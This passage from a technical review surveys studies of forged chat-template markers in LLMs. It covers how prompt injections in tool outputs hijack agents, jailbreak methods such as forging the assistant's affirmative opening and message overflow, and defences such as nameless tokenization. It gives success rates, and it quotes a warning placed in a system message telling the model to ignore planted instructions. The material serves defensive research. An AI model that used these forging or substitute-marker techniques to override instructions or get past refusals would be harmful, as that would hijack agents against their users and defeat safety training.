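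Counted by configuration, about half are exposed (33 of 67), but these belong to popular models. The 33 exposed configurations had between 1 and 19 usable markers, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13 tool and reasoning markers that the option did not cover, GLM-4.5 had 10 and the Qwen3 models had 6, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss had none. Only four of the 400 models left a marker for a speaker's role exposed in this way.

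Both audits tested tokenizer files, so their percentages describe what a developer gets by downloading a popular model and turning on the recommended option. They don't measure the share of running services an attacker could exploit, because a company can add its own checks before text reaches the tokenizer.

### Deleting, masking and escaping markers

A server can search each message for markers before tokenization and delete them, replace them with a neutral placeholder (masking), or swap their characters for similar-looking ones that don't match the table (escaping). Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered spellings of markers to see how many still produced a reserved id. Without any defence, 27.3% did. Turning on split_special_tokens reduced the rate to 5.1%, though it was 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B. Every filter that searched for markers reduced the rate to zero.

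But filters also change harmless text. Suppose a programmer pastes in a log file and asks why the conversation in it stopped early. If the cause is a stray end-of-turn marker, a filter that deletes markers will remove it before the model can read it. Zhan and colleagues add that deletion can't be undone, because a message with a marker and the same message without one are identical after filtering.

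To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues wrote 200 test items around short blocks of text, such as an excerpt from a server log, that contained the model's own markers. The model had to copy the block exactly, name the first marker in it, count the markers, or rewrite the block with every marker replaced by the word "REDACTED". The scores are the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five open models:

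| Treatment of markers | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Mask | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escape | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The score is low without a defence, even though the text is unchanged, because the markers in the block arrive as reserved ids and the model has to produce a reserved id itself to copy one. If that id is the one that ends a turn, the reply stops there. Deletion lowers the average further, to 2.2%, because the model can't copy characters it never received. Masking and escaping leave something in the marker's place that a model can count or replace.

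### Nameless tokenization

The method that scored 59.9% leaves the message alone and changes the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues start from a condition that a safe tokenizer has to meet. Let C be the set of reserved ids that the chat template uses, and let E(t) be the ids that the tokenizer produces from a text t. Nobody can forge a marker by typing if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

which means that no text ever produces a reserved id. An ordinary tokenizer fails as soon as t is a marker. It has to fail, because the server uses the same function to encode its own markers.

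Nameless tokenization splits the work between two parts of the software. To encode messages, the software copies the tokenizer, empties the copy's table of added tokens, and removes the step that adds start and end markers. The copy has the same vocabulary and splits ordinary words in the same way, but no string maps to a reserved id. The reserved ids and their learned vectors still exist in the model, but they have no names in the copy, hence the term "nameless".

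The rest of the software writes the genuine markers. It renders the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go, finds the markers that came from the template, and replaces them directly with their ids. Everything between two markers goes through the copied tokenizer in one piece. For the first turn of the Qwen3 chat described earlier, the software writes 151644, passes the role name, the line break and "Hello assistant" to the copied tokenizer together, and then writes 151645. If the user had typed an opening marker after the greeting, the copied tokenizer would have split it into six ordinary tokens.

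Nameless tokenization encodes the text between markers in one piece, which keeps the ids for normal messages unchanged. On 296 test items without an attack, it gave the same ids as the standard method for all five models. Average accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% for the standard method. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to gpt-oss-20b, whose answers vary slightly from run to run. The test with altered spellings produced no reserved ids.

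The gain is large but uneven on text that contains markers. Models copied blocks correctly 74.0% of the time and named the first marker 81.2% of the time. They were slightly worse at redacting markers than they were with masking or escaping, perhaps because a placeholder is easier to spot and replace than a marker split into several pieces.

The idea has a precedent at Mistral, the French AI company. Its documentation describes control tokens that users can never type because they don't exist as strings. Mistral's *Tool Calling* guide applies this to the boundaries of tool calls and tool results, which the company's software writes as ids. But when Yang and colleagues used standard tokenization with Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, typed markers did become reserved ids, so the protection seems to depend on the software that runs the model.

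Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder and found two mistakes that are easy to miss. One is relying on split_special_tokens, which skips unflagged markers. The other is sending text straight to the subword model, which avoids the table but also skips the normaliser and the pre-tokeniser. This drops leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji, but it handles the plain characters of a marker correctly, so a developer who tests only markers would think it worked. Their own encoder removes only the table entries. It left every token unchanged in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks mentioned earlier, and in 17 more from another benchmark.

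Emptying the table is enough only if nothing else can produce the reserved ids. In Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 model, five tool markers have ids inside the ordinary vocabulary, so the subword model could still produce them. For such cases, Zhan and colleagues forbid the reserved ids and have the encoder find the shortest encoding of the text that uses only the remaining tokens. Such an encoding always exists because the vocabulary includes a token for every possible byte.

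### What the fix leaves open

Yang and colleagues guarantee only that text can't turn into a reserved id. The guarantee doesn't cover services that let callers send ids directly or that rebuild prompts in another part of their software. It also requires the server to know which parts of a prompt came from outside. An attacker can still write instructions in plain language. The model itself hasn't changed, so developers who want it to resist such instructions have to train it to do so.

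The fidelity test, which used blocks of text that Yang and colleagues constructed, shows that filters destroy markers in honest text. How often honest text contains markers is unknown. A customer-service bot may almost never encounter them, in which case deleting them would do little harm. A coding assistant is more likely to encounter them, as krzysztop did.

A forged marker still looks like a marker after it loses its reserved id, and a model may respond to its appearance alone. In one test by Yang and colleagues, injected instructions behind a forged system turn succeeded more often with nameless tokenization (68.0%) than without it (46.9%).

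## Why a model obeys a forged turn marker

A forged marker reaches the model either as a reserved id or as ordinary tokens that spell out its characters. A server can prevent user input from being encoded as the reserved id, but it can't stop attackers from writing text that looks like a new turn. How much a tokenizer fix reduces the attack's success therefore depends on how much of that success comes from the id rather than the text.

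### What ChatInject left open

ChatInject did not separate the two. In that experiment, Chang and colleagues raised average prompt-injection success on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%. The plain and forged attacks contained the same words, a demand for attention followed by the planted instruction. The forged attack added the target model's own markers, so the demand seemed to come from the system and the instruction from the user. All six models became easier to hijack, but by very different amounts. Success rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 6.1% to 19.3% on Grok-2, whose template separates speakers only lightly.

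Markers from another model's template worked less well. gpt-oss-120b carried out the planted task in 10.8% of cases with Qwen3's markers and in none with GLM-4.5's. When Chang and colleagues rewrote the correct markers in similar-looking characters, success fell to 0.3% on gpt-oss-120b and from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen3, the same rates as the plain attack. This seems to support the view that models respond to the marker's token id, but swapping the characters changes the text as well as the tokens. The models also ran on hosted services, where Chang and colleagues could not see which ids the forged markers became.

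### Identical text, different ids

Zhan and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed only the token ids. For example, if a weather service's reply contained a forged marker and an instruction to turn off the heating, they would encode the reply twice, once with the marker as its reserved id and once as ordinary tokens. Both versions decode to the same bytes (the stored form of the characters), so any difference in the model's behaviour must come from the tokens.

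Splitting the markers also made the prompts 7 to 33 tokens longer, and an unusual division of text into tokens can itself change what a model does. Zhan and colleagues therefore added a control. It kept the reserved ids but broke up ordinary words elsewhere in the tool's output, until the prompt had exactly as many tokens as the split version. The value of the reserved id is then

gap = ASR(control) − ASR(split)

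Most of the tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives an agent a user's task and a tool result with an instruction planted in it. An attack succeeds if the agent's next reply calls the tool the attacker wanted. In the "direct harm" cases, that tool does something harmful, and in the "data stealing" cases, it passes on the user's data.

On the direct-harm cases, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the forged turn 98.2% of the time with reserved ids, 97.8% in the control and 39.7% with split markers. The extra tokens lowered the rate by 0.4 points, and losing the ids lowered it by another 58. Zhan and colleagues also tried the same injection with role labels in plain words, such as "System:", and the model obeyed 51.6% of the time. The split markers did 12 points worse than that, so on this model the marker's appearance hurt the attack, and the template's whole advantage came from the ids.

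The other models, with 400 cases in each row and gaps calculated before rounding, came out as follows:

| Model | Cases | Plain words | Split markers | Control | Reserved ids | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
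| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

Qwen3-8B is the exception. With split markers it still obeyed 75.3% of the direct-harm instructions, against 20.4% with plain labels, so the marker text added about 55 points and the token id added 8. In the data-stealing cases the id made no measurable difference. On Qwen3-32B the id added more, 18.0 points in the direct-harm cases. Qwen3-8B apparently recognises the exact spelling of its own markers even when they are split. Capitalising one letter in each split marker lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points, whereas the same change moved the rate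 by less than 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B and the larger Qwen3-32B.

Zhan and colleagues also tried two other forged conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gaps were 55 and 62 points, close to the original. On Qwen3-8B, one conversation gave a gap of 19 points and the other gave none. With the latter, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time in every version, which makes a gap hard to see.

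The gap also appeared in AgentDojo's longer tasks. It was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B, close to the 8.1 in the direct-harm cases, and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 18.0 in those cases. Attacks succeed less often in AgentDojo, so their success rate has less room to fall. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.1% in the control to 6.7% with split markers. That is a drop of about two thirds, slightly larger than the proportional drop on InjecAgent.

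### The vector, the training and the reasoning

To test why reserved ids work, Zhan and colleagues kept every token in place and replaced only the vector at each marker's position. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack still succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different special token and 98.4% with that of the most similar ordinary token. It succeeded only 58.4% of the time with the average of the vectors for the marker's ordinary pieces. The attack on Llama therefore depends on the right kind of vector rather than one particular id, and averaging the pieces of a split marker doesn't produce that kind. Qwen3-8B again depended less on the vector, with the attack succeeding between 76.9% and 86.9% of the time whichever vector was used.

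The preference for reserved markers comes from instruction tuning. Base models don't end their turns, so the researchers could not count their tool calls. Instead, they compared the scores, called logits, that a model gave to the attacker's tool and the user's tool at the point where it had to name one. A shift of x in the difference between two logits multiplies the odds by eˣ. In the tuned version of Qwen3-8B, the reserved markers shifted the scores by 0.68 towards the attacker's tool, which roughly doubles its odds. In the base version, they shifted the scores by 0.46 towards the user's tool. In Qwen3-1.7B, the shift towards the attacker's tool was 0.15 before tuning and 7.82 after it, and the latter multiplies the odds by about 2,500. Tuning changed Seed-OSS-36B in the same direction.

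Zhan and colleagues attribute this to training, where reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries. The markers' vectors therefore become a reliable signal that a new turn has begun, and a forged marker with the same vector produces the same signal.

Without that vector, a model has to infer from the text that somebody new is speaking. Qwen3-8B seems to do this while it reasons. When Zhan and colleagues turned off the reasoning it normally writes before acting, success with split markers dropped from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved ids rose slightly, widening the gap between them from 8 points to 50. Many of the failed attacks ended with no tool call. So the reasoning helped the attacker here by letting the model infer a change of speaker that a reserved id would have signaled directly.

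If a suitable vector is enough, an attacker can get around a defence that removes only the reserved ids. Zhan and colleagues simulated an attacker who searches for substitute markers that contain no reserved id, picks the best on one set of cases and uses it on another. On Llama-3.1-8B, this attacker succeeded 92.2% of the time against the defence, compared with 98.0% without it. Across the four models, the defence lowered attack success by only 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. On three of them, the best substitutes had vectors similar to the marker's but did not resemble it in spelling. Encoding markers as ordinary text therefore stops a standard forged turn on most of these models, but it is much less effective against an attacker who can search for substitutes on a copy of the model.

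### An earlier test that found no effect

Seven months earlier, in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and reached the opposite conclusion. Splitting the markers into single characters lowered the probability of the target tool call from 100.00% to 99.99%, while removing their brackets lowered it to 0.05%. The researchers concluded that the attack depends on tag-style text, not on particular special tokens.

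Zhan and colleagues applied the same character-by-character split to their own cases on Qwen3-8B, and the attack's success rate fell by 54 points. But the probability that the model would name the attacker's tool fell only from 99.998% to 99.860%. They measured this probability by writing the beginning of a tool call themselves, which rules out failures where the model makes no call. The drop was also small because the probability started so high. On Llama-3.1-8B, where it started at 95.5%, the same split lowered it to 55.7%.

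Deng and colleagues also kept only cases in which the attack worked with markers and failed without them. Applying the same filter to the newer data left the gaps about the same or made them larger, so this selection doesn't explain their result.

The reconstruction is convincing but may not be exact, because Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the tool-call token, which is part of what Zhan and colleagues supplied. Deng and colleagues did show that, on Qwen3-8B, text that looks like a marker produces much of the effect. But they should not have inferred from one model, with a measure near its maximum, that the ids hardly matter.

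### When the appearance is enough

The result from Yang and colleagues, who devised nameless tokenization, looks much closer to Deng and colleagues' conclusion. They gave five models 296 short text tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In the user's message, they planted an instruction to reply with a fixed, harmless code, and they counted the attack as successful if the code appeared in the reply.

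The models obeyed 62.4% of the time with no marker, 92.8% with a forged user turn in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with the reserved token ids. The marker's appearance therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and the reserved ids added another 7.1. With misspelled markers, the models still obeyed 93.0% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's message as data and to ignore any instructions in it. The success rates with and without that sentence were:

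| Model | No marker | Marker as text | Reserved ids | No marker, with warning | Marker as text, with warning | Reserved ids, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 67.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
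| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, the warning stopped nearly all plain instructions but almost none of the forged turns with reserved ids. Removing the ids cut attack success by half on one model and by three quarters on the other. Averaged over all five models with the warning in place, the reserved ids add about 27 points to attack success and the appearance of a turn adds about 10. The other three models behaved differently, however. Gemma-4-31B resisted almost everything, gpt-oss-20b obeyed almost everything, and Qwen3.8-27B obeyed a bare instruction more often than a forged turn.

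### Why the two studies disagree

Without the warning, four of the five models in Yang and colleagues' experiment were already close to 100% when the markers were only text, so the id could add at most 2 points. The fifth, Ministral-3-8B, had more room to rise and gained 32.8 points, which accounts for most of the 7.1-point average gain. The other four gained less than one point on average.

A ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with a differently worded instruction, which asked for a verification code. Ministral-3-8B obeyed about two thirds of the time in all three conditions, so the id didn't raise the rate even though it could have gone higher. Across the five models, the id lowered the rate by 1.2 points with this wording.

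The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement either, because both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, the reserved id made a difference of 0.3 points in one study and 58 points in the other.

Where the instruction was planted probably matters more. Yang and colleagues placed it in a user's message, and users are entitled to give instructions, while Zhan and colleagues placed it in a tool's output, which the model should treat as information. The added warning puts the user's message in much the same position as a tool result, and the two studies then nearly agree. With the warning, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 98.3% of the forged turns with ids and 50.0% without them. Another of Zhan and colleagues' forged conversations, which similarly contained an invented assistant reply and then a new user turn, succeeded 100.0% of the time with ids and 45.4% without.

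The token id probably matters most where the model has some reason to ignore the surrounding text. If the model would follow an instruction there anyway, a string that looks like a marker is enough. This explanation rests on a comparison between two studies, not a controlled test. The studies also used different planted instructions. One told the model to print a code, and the other told it to call a harmful tool, which is a much bigger step.

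Using reserved ids can even lower an attack's success rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, forged system turns succeeded 25.7% of the time when their markers were encoded as reserved ids and 90.9% of the time when they were encoded as ordinary text. This is probably because a real boundary moves the instruction out of the user's current turn, and the model replies to whatever comes after the boundary. Markers encoded as ordinary text leave the instruction inside the turn that the model is about to answer.

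Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already observed this effect of boundaries with harmless questions in *Separator Injection Attack*. They put two questions into one message and gave it to four models, all now old. On average, the models slightly favoured the first question. When the researchers inserted a user marker between the questions, the models prioritised the second 95.6% of the time, as if they had already answered the first. The researchers did not test the effect of the marker's text separately from that of its token ID.

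### Inferring the speaker from style

How a passage is written also affects which role a model attributes it to. Ye and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. They wrapped each passage of ordinary web text in every role's markers in turn and trained the classifier to predict the role. Because the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only how the markers change the model's internal state.

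They then wrapped genuine user messages in tool markers. On four open models, the classifier gave an average probability of 76 to 88% that the text belonged to the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. Writing like a user had the same internal effect as a user marker, and it outweighed the actual tool markers.

A plain statement that text comes from the user can have this effect too. Ye and colleagues planted the same instruction in web pages with 212 different introductions, some of which made this claim. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the classifier rated the instruction least like a user's text, and 70% of the time when it rated the instruction most like a user's text. Some introductions may have been more persuasive for other reasons, so the correlation doesn't prove that the agent obeyed because it mistook the instruction for the user's.

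The four models came from the Qwen3, gpt-oss and Nvidia Nemotron-3 families, and none was a Llama model. Style may matter less in other models, since a Qwen3 model also relied most on text in the identical-bytes experiment.

Training explains why models use such unreliable cues. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that models often learn to tell roles apart by the type of task or by how near a passage is to the start of the text. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, say that a very small network could identify every speaker correctly by finding the last special token and reading the role name after it. But in ordinary training conversations, a message's style, its position and the nearest role name also give the right answer, so nothing pushes the model towards the special token, the one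 cue an attacker can't fake. When Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist imitations of a user's style, it remained vulnerable to imitations of the template.

Edelman and colleagues also challenge the idea that splitting markers makes them mostly harmless. They combined forged markers with wording typical of a user and sent them to closed models, whose services they assume treat such strings as ordinary text. They then compared how often each model performed an AgentDojo task for the attacker with how often it performed the same task when the real user asked. The attacker succeeded about as often as the user on GPT-5.4 (47.8% versus 49.8%) and Claude Opus 5 (29.7% versus 28.6%), but less often on Claude Opus 4.8 (22.0% versus 34.8%).

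This is compatible with the large gaps on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4.5. Edelman and colleagues forged style and markers together, on newer models, and let the attacker place any text in a tool's output without the filtering that some tools apply. They did not test a version with reserved ids for comparison. Where the imitation already matches the real user, though, a reserved id could add little. Developers who split forged markers block one route, but a well-written imitation may still get through.

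### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

The experiments that separate a marker's text from its id all measured prompt injection. Applying them to jailbreaks is an inference.

Part of it probably carries over from tool results to user messages, since a vector that signals a new turn should do so in both. A jailbreaker could use that signal to forge an affirmative opening to the model's reply.

But the gain in these experiments came mostly from giving text the user's authority, which a jailbreaker already has. Forging a user turn adds no authority to a request that the model already refuses from its real user. Edelman and colleagues likewise don't count a refusal as a failure of the forgery if the model would also refuse the user. A jailbreak needs the forged turn to weaken the refusal itself, which neither identical-bytes prompts nor planted codes test. Zhu and colleagues come closer in *MetaBreak*,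 which tested substitutes for special tokens directly in jailbreaks.

In their one jailbreak test, Ye and colleagues added invented reasoning to 313 harmful requests, imitating the style of the target model's own reasoning. The plain requests succeeded at most 4% of the time. Adding the reasoning raised success to between 17% and 52% on three GPT-5 models and above 80% on o4-mini and two gpt-oss models. When the researchers rewrote the same arguments in a different style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Imitating a role can therefore get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, without any reserved id, at least when the role is the model's own reasoning.

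## Adding special tokens to known jailbreaks: the first results

Researchers were adding chat markers to jailbreaks well before anyone distinguished a marker's text from its reserved token id. Most of this work dates from 2024, and developers have since replaced nearly all the models it studied. The main claim was that adding a forged marker makes almost any existing jailbreak succeed more often.

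### Early observations

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) collected over 126,000 prompt injections from an online game. Each player wrote instructions telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only in response to a secret code, and other players tried to make the model say it without the code. Some attackers began with the marker that opens a ChatGPT message, to make the model treat the defender's instructions as unrelated earlier text. Players also found that asking the model to write the closing marker often made OpenAI's service return an error partway through the reply, which a defender could use to block attacks. Users should not have been able to enter the real token through OpenAI's service, but the typed string evidently still affected some part of its software.

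Players eventually settled on blocks of repeated characters, instead of markers, to separate an attack from the text before it. Forging a role may have helped little against GPT-3.5 Turbo anyway. The model resisted attacks about equally well when Toyer and colleagues changed which messages counted as "system" and which as "user". Players also borrowed and combined each other's tricks. Toyer and colleagues report that this often made attacks stronger, but they didn't measure by how much.

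Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a marker. They put 60 harmful questions into 77 human-written jailbreak prompts and tried each combination five times on Llama 2, for a total of 23,100 attempts. Llama 2's template puts one marker before the user's message and another after it. Leaving out the closing marker raised the success rate from 3.3% to 13.9%, while leaving out the opening marker made little difference.

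The effect in the same experiment looks smaller when counted by question. With 385 attempts per question, 50 of the 60 questions already had at least one successful attempt, so the count could rise only by 10, to 60.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a message without its closing marker looks unfinished, so the model continues it instead of answering. This fits their most extreme case, a prompt written as a text to be continued, which went from 0 successes in 300 attempts to 274 when they removed the marker. But two role-play prompts worked less often without it, falling from 96 successes to 56 and from 58 to 35, and they had no explanation for this. Only someone who controls the template can remove the genuine marker, so a user who can only send messages has to add a forged one instead.

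### Virtual Context

*Virtual Context* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2024) used a forged marker to supply the affirmative opening that many jailbreaks try to induce. If a model is trained to refuse questions about card tricks, the attacker sends such a question, then a copy of the marker that separates a user's message from the reply, and then words such as "Sure, the trick works like this". If the model treats the marker as real, it continues from those words as if they began its own answer. The effect is the same as prefilling, but the attacker only has to know the marker and send a user message. The attacker can also wrap the question in an existing jailbreak first.

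Zhou and colleagues added the forged opening to four jailbreaks and tested them with 104 AdvBench requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna-13B, Mixtral and Llama-2-70B. GPT-4 also rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The averages over the five models were:

| Jailbreak | ASR alone | ASR with forged opening | Gain in points | Harm score alone | Harm score with forged opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
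| GCG | 10.4% | 65.4% | 55.0 | 1.54 | 3.73 |
| AutoDAN | 37.5% | 74.6% | 37.1 | 3.41 | 3.43 |
| DeepInception | 55.8% | 73.9% | 18.0 | 2.90 | 3.41 |
| PAIR | 29.4% | 68.9% | 39.5 | 1.75 | 2.92 |

The four gains average 37.4 percentage points, which Zhou and colleagues round to "approximately 40%". With special tokens added, GCG succeeded about six times as often, and DeepInception about a third more often.

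### Testing the 40-point claim

The averages include some large losses. DeepInception's success rate fell from 89.8% to 67.3% on GPT-3.5 and from 76.9% to 59.8% on Vicuna. Its average still rose because it gained 55.8 points on GPT-4 and 69.2 on Llama 2, where it had rarely worked before. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DeepInception's long nested stories draw the model's attention away from the marker.

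The judge is a bigger problem. It counted a reply as a success if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, and a forged opening is meant to make the model skip those phrases. The list was also very broad and included the word "never", so a complete explanation of a card trick would have counted as a refusal if it warned the reader never to show the bottom card.

Harm scores didn't always rise with success rates. AutoDAN's success rate doubled, but its average harm score barely moved, from 3.41 to 3.43. On Vicuna, its success rate rose slightly while its harm score fell from 4.16 to 2.11, so the forged opening apparently made the answers less harmful. The harm scores for GCG and PAIR rose substantially, so their gains in success rate can't be only an artefact of phrase matching.

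However, GCG's success rate without special tokens was artificially low, because Zhou and colleagues reused suffixes optimised on Llama 2 instead of searching for new ones on each model. On GPT-4, the reused suffixes never worked. Much of the 55-point gain therefore comes from adding a working technique to one that had mostly failed.

The marker also does not easily explain the results on the GPT models. Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed, Zhou and colleagues used the special tokens that OpenAI had declared for GPT-2, without confirming that the newer models recognised them. The average gain was largest on GPT-4, at 60.7 points, compared with 23.2 on Vicuna and 28.1 on Mixtral, whose templates are both public. Attack success had more room to rise on GPT-4, but a guessed marker should not have worked better than a correct one.

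The example prompt that Zhou and colleagues print also disguises the spelling of the request, which is a jailbreak technique in its own right and may also have helped. They say that the disguise improved the results and that the forged opening is still the core of the method, but their main results don't show how much each contributed.

The forged opening alone raised average ASR from about 1% to 54.6%. Adding another jailbreak raised it by about 16 points more, to an average of 70.7% across the four combinations. However, in 6 of the 20 pairs of model and jailbreak, the combination succeeded less often than the forged opening alone. The forged opening's harm score of 3.82 was also higher than the average for any of the four combinations.

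The pooled rate gives a stricter test. If success with the jailbreak and success with the forged opening were independent on each model, an attacker who tried them in separate prompts would have done about as well:

| Jailbreak | Both in one prompt | Tried separately, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| AutoDAN | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| DeepInception | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| PAIR | 68.9% | 67.1% |

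With 104 requests, chance can move a single model's success rate by up to about 10 points, so differences this small are weak evidence of synergy. In *MetaBreak*, Zhu and colleagues later retested the attack on models behind real serving software.

### ChatBug: altered formats and overflow

In *ChatBug*, also from June 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested attackers with more control. In their first attack, the attacker removes the template's markers or replaces them with another model's, so the request no longer has the format in which the model learned to refuse. In the second, called message overflow, the attacker keeps the template but continues past the end of the user's turn and writes the first words of the assistant's. Virtual Context tries to get the same result from inside a user message by forging the start of the assistant's turn, whereas an overflow attacker writes in the real one.

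Anyone running an open model can change its chat template and start its reply. Among providers of closed models in 2024, Microsoft's Azure service let customers write the whole prompt for GPT-3.5, including the template's markers. Anthropic let customers start Claude's reply but not change its template, and OpenAI's own service allowed neither.

Jiang and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests and scored the replies with two judges. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of replies without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content, classified as harmful. The last column uses five openings per request, written by an uncensored model.

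| Model | Plain request | Markers removed | Overflow, fixed opening | Overflow, generated openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 98.5% / 89.4% | 98.8% / 95.2% |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 89.8% / 83.8% | 96.2% / 90.4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 46.0% / 36.4% | 51.0% / 31.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 92.1% / 84.2% | 100.0% / 94.1% |
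| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | 51.7% / 51.0% | 65.2% / 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 10.2% / 2.1% | not possible | 70.2% / 83.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2% / 0.0% | not possible | 33.5% / 8.5% | 90.6% / 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.4% / 0.0% | not possible | 56.0% / 24.2% | 68.3% / 48.1% |

The judges' scores differ most for Vicuna with its markers removed. It avoided refusal phrases 90.6% of the time, but Llama Guard 2 classified only 40.4% of the replies as harmful. Without the markers, the model may not process the prompt as a conversation and may ramble or repeat itself, which phrase matching counts as a success. The gap is much smaller for the fixed opening on Vicuna. On Gemini, the fixed opening scored higher with Llama Guard 2 than with phrase matching, presumably because some replies contained both a refusal phrase and a harmful answer.

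Overflow raised the attack success rate on all eight models under both judges, which is strong evidence that these models depended heavily on the first words of the reply. Altering the format was less reliable. With other models' markers, Mistral's rate under Llama Guard 2 fell from 22.9% to 9.0% for one template and 4.6% for another. Llama 3 hardly changed with the first template, and Vicuna became far less safe. Jiang and colleagues checked whether tokenization could explain these differences. It can't, because Vicuna and Llama 2 share a vocabulary and split the foreign markers identically, yet Vicuna gave harmful replies 37.9% of the time and Llama 2 only 3.3%.

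They also found that removing the markers raised the probability of the first ten tokens of a particular harmful reply by a factor of about 10¹⁰, averaged over 50 requests. Making each of the ten tokens ten times as likely is enough to produce this increase, and the reply may still be improbable if its probability started near zero.

### Combining ChatBug with other jailbreaks

Jiang and colleagues then added their attacks to three jailbreaks on Llama 2, the most resistant of the open models. Two were GCG and GPTFuzzer. The third, ArtPrompt, replaces sensitive words with pictures made of text characters. The table shows their results under Llama Guard 2, with the pooled rate that independence would predict:

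| Jailbreak | ASR alone | Added attack | Added attack alone | Tried separately, if independent | Both in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32.9% | Markers removed | 12.7% | 41.4% | 51.2% |
| GCG | 32.9% | Fixed opening | 36.4% | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.3% | Markers removed | 12.7% | 19.1% | 83.3% |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.3% | Fixed opening | 36.4% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| ArtPrompt | 5.8% | Markers removed | 12.7% | 17.7% | 94.0% |
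| ArtPrompt | 5.8% | Fixed opening | 36.4% | 40.1% | 15.8% |

GPTFuzzer and ArtPrompt each worked on fewer than 8% of requests, and removing the markers alone worked on 12.7%. With the markers removed, GPTFuzzer reached 83.3% and ArtPrompt 94.0%. Both are far above the pooled rates, and with hundreds of requests, chance can't explain the difference. The text-continuation prompt that Xu and colleagues tested suggests a reason. Without markers, Llama 2 mostly continues text, and a long jailbreak prompt sets up a document in which the harmful answer comes next, while a bare request gives it little to continue.

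The fixed opening combined less well with the same two jailbreaks. It raised their success rates, but both combinations did worse than the opening alone. ArtPrompt with the fixed opening never produced a refusal phrase, but only 15.8% of the replies were harmful. The model may have agreed to help without working out the words hidden in the picture. The rate rose to 67.7% when the opening also named the task in plain words, which fits this explanation because the opening then supplied those words.

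Even on a single model, a combination can succeed far more often than either attack alone, or less often than the better of the two. The strongest combinations required the attacker to control the template, and an attacker with that much control over Llama 2 could also change its weights.

### The cost of training against ChatBug

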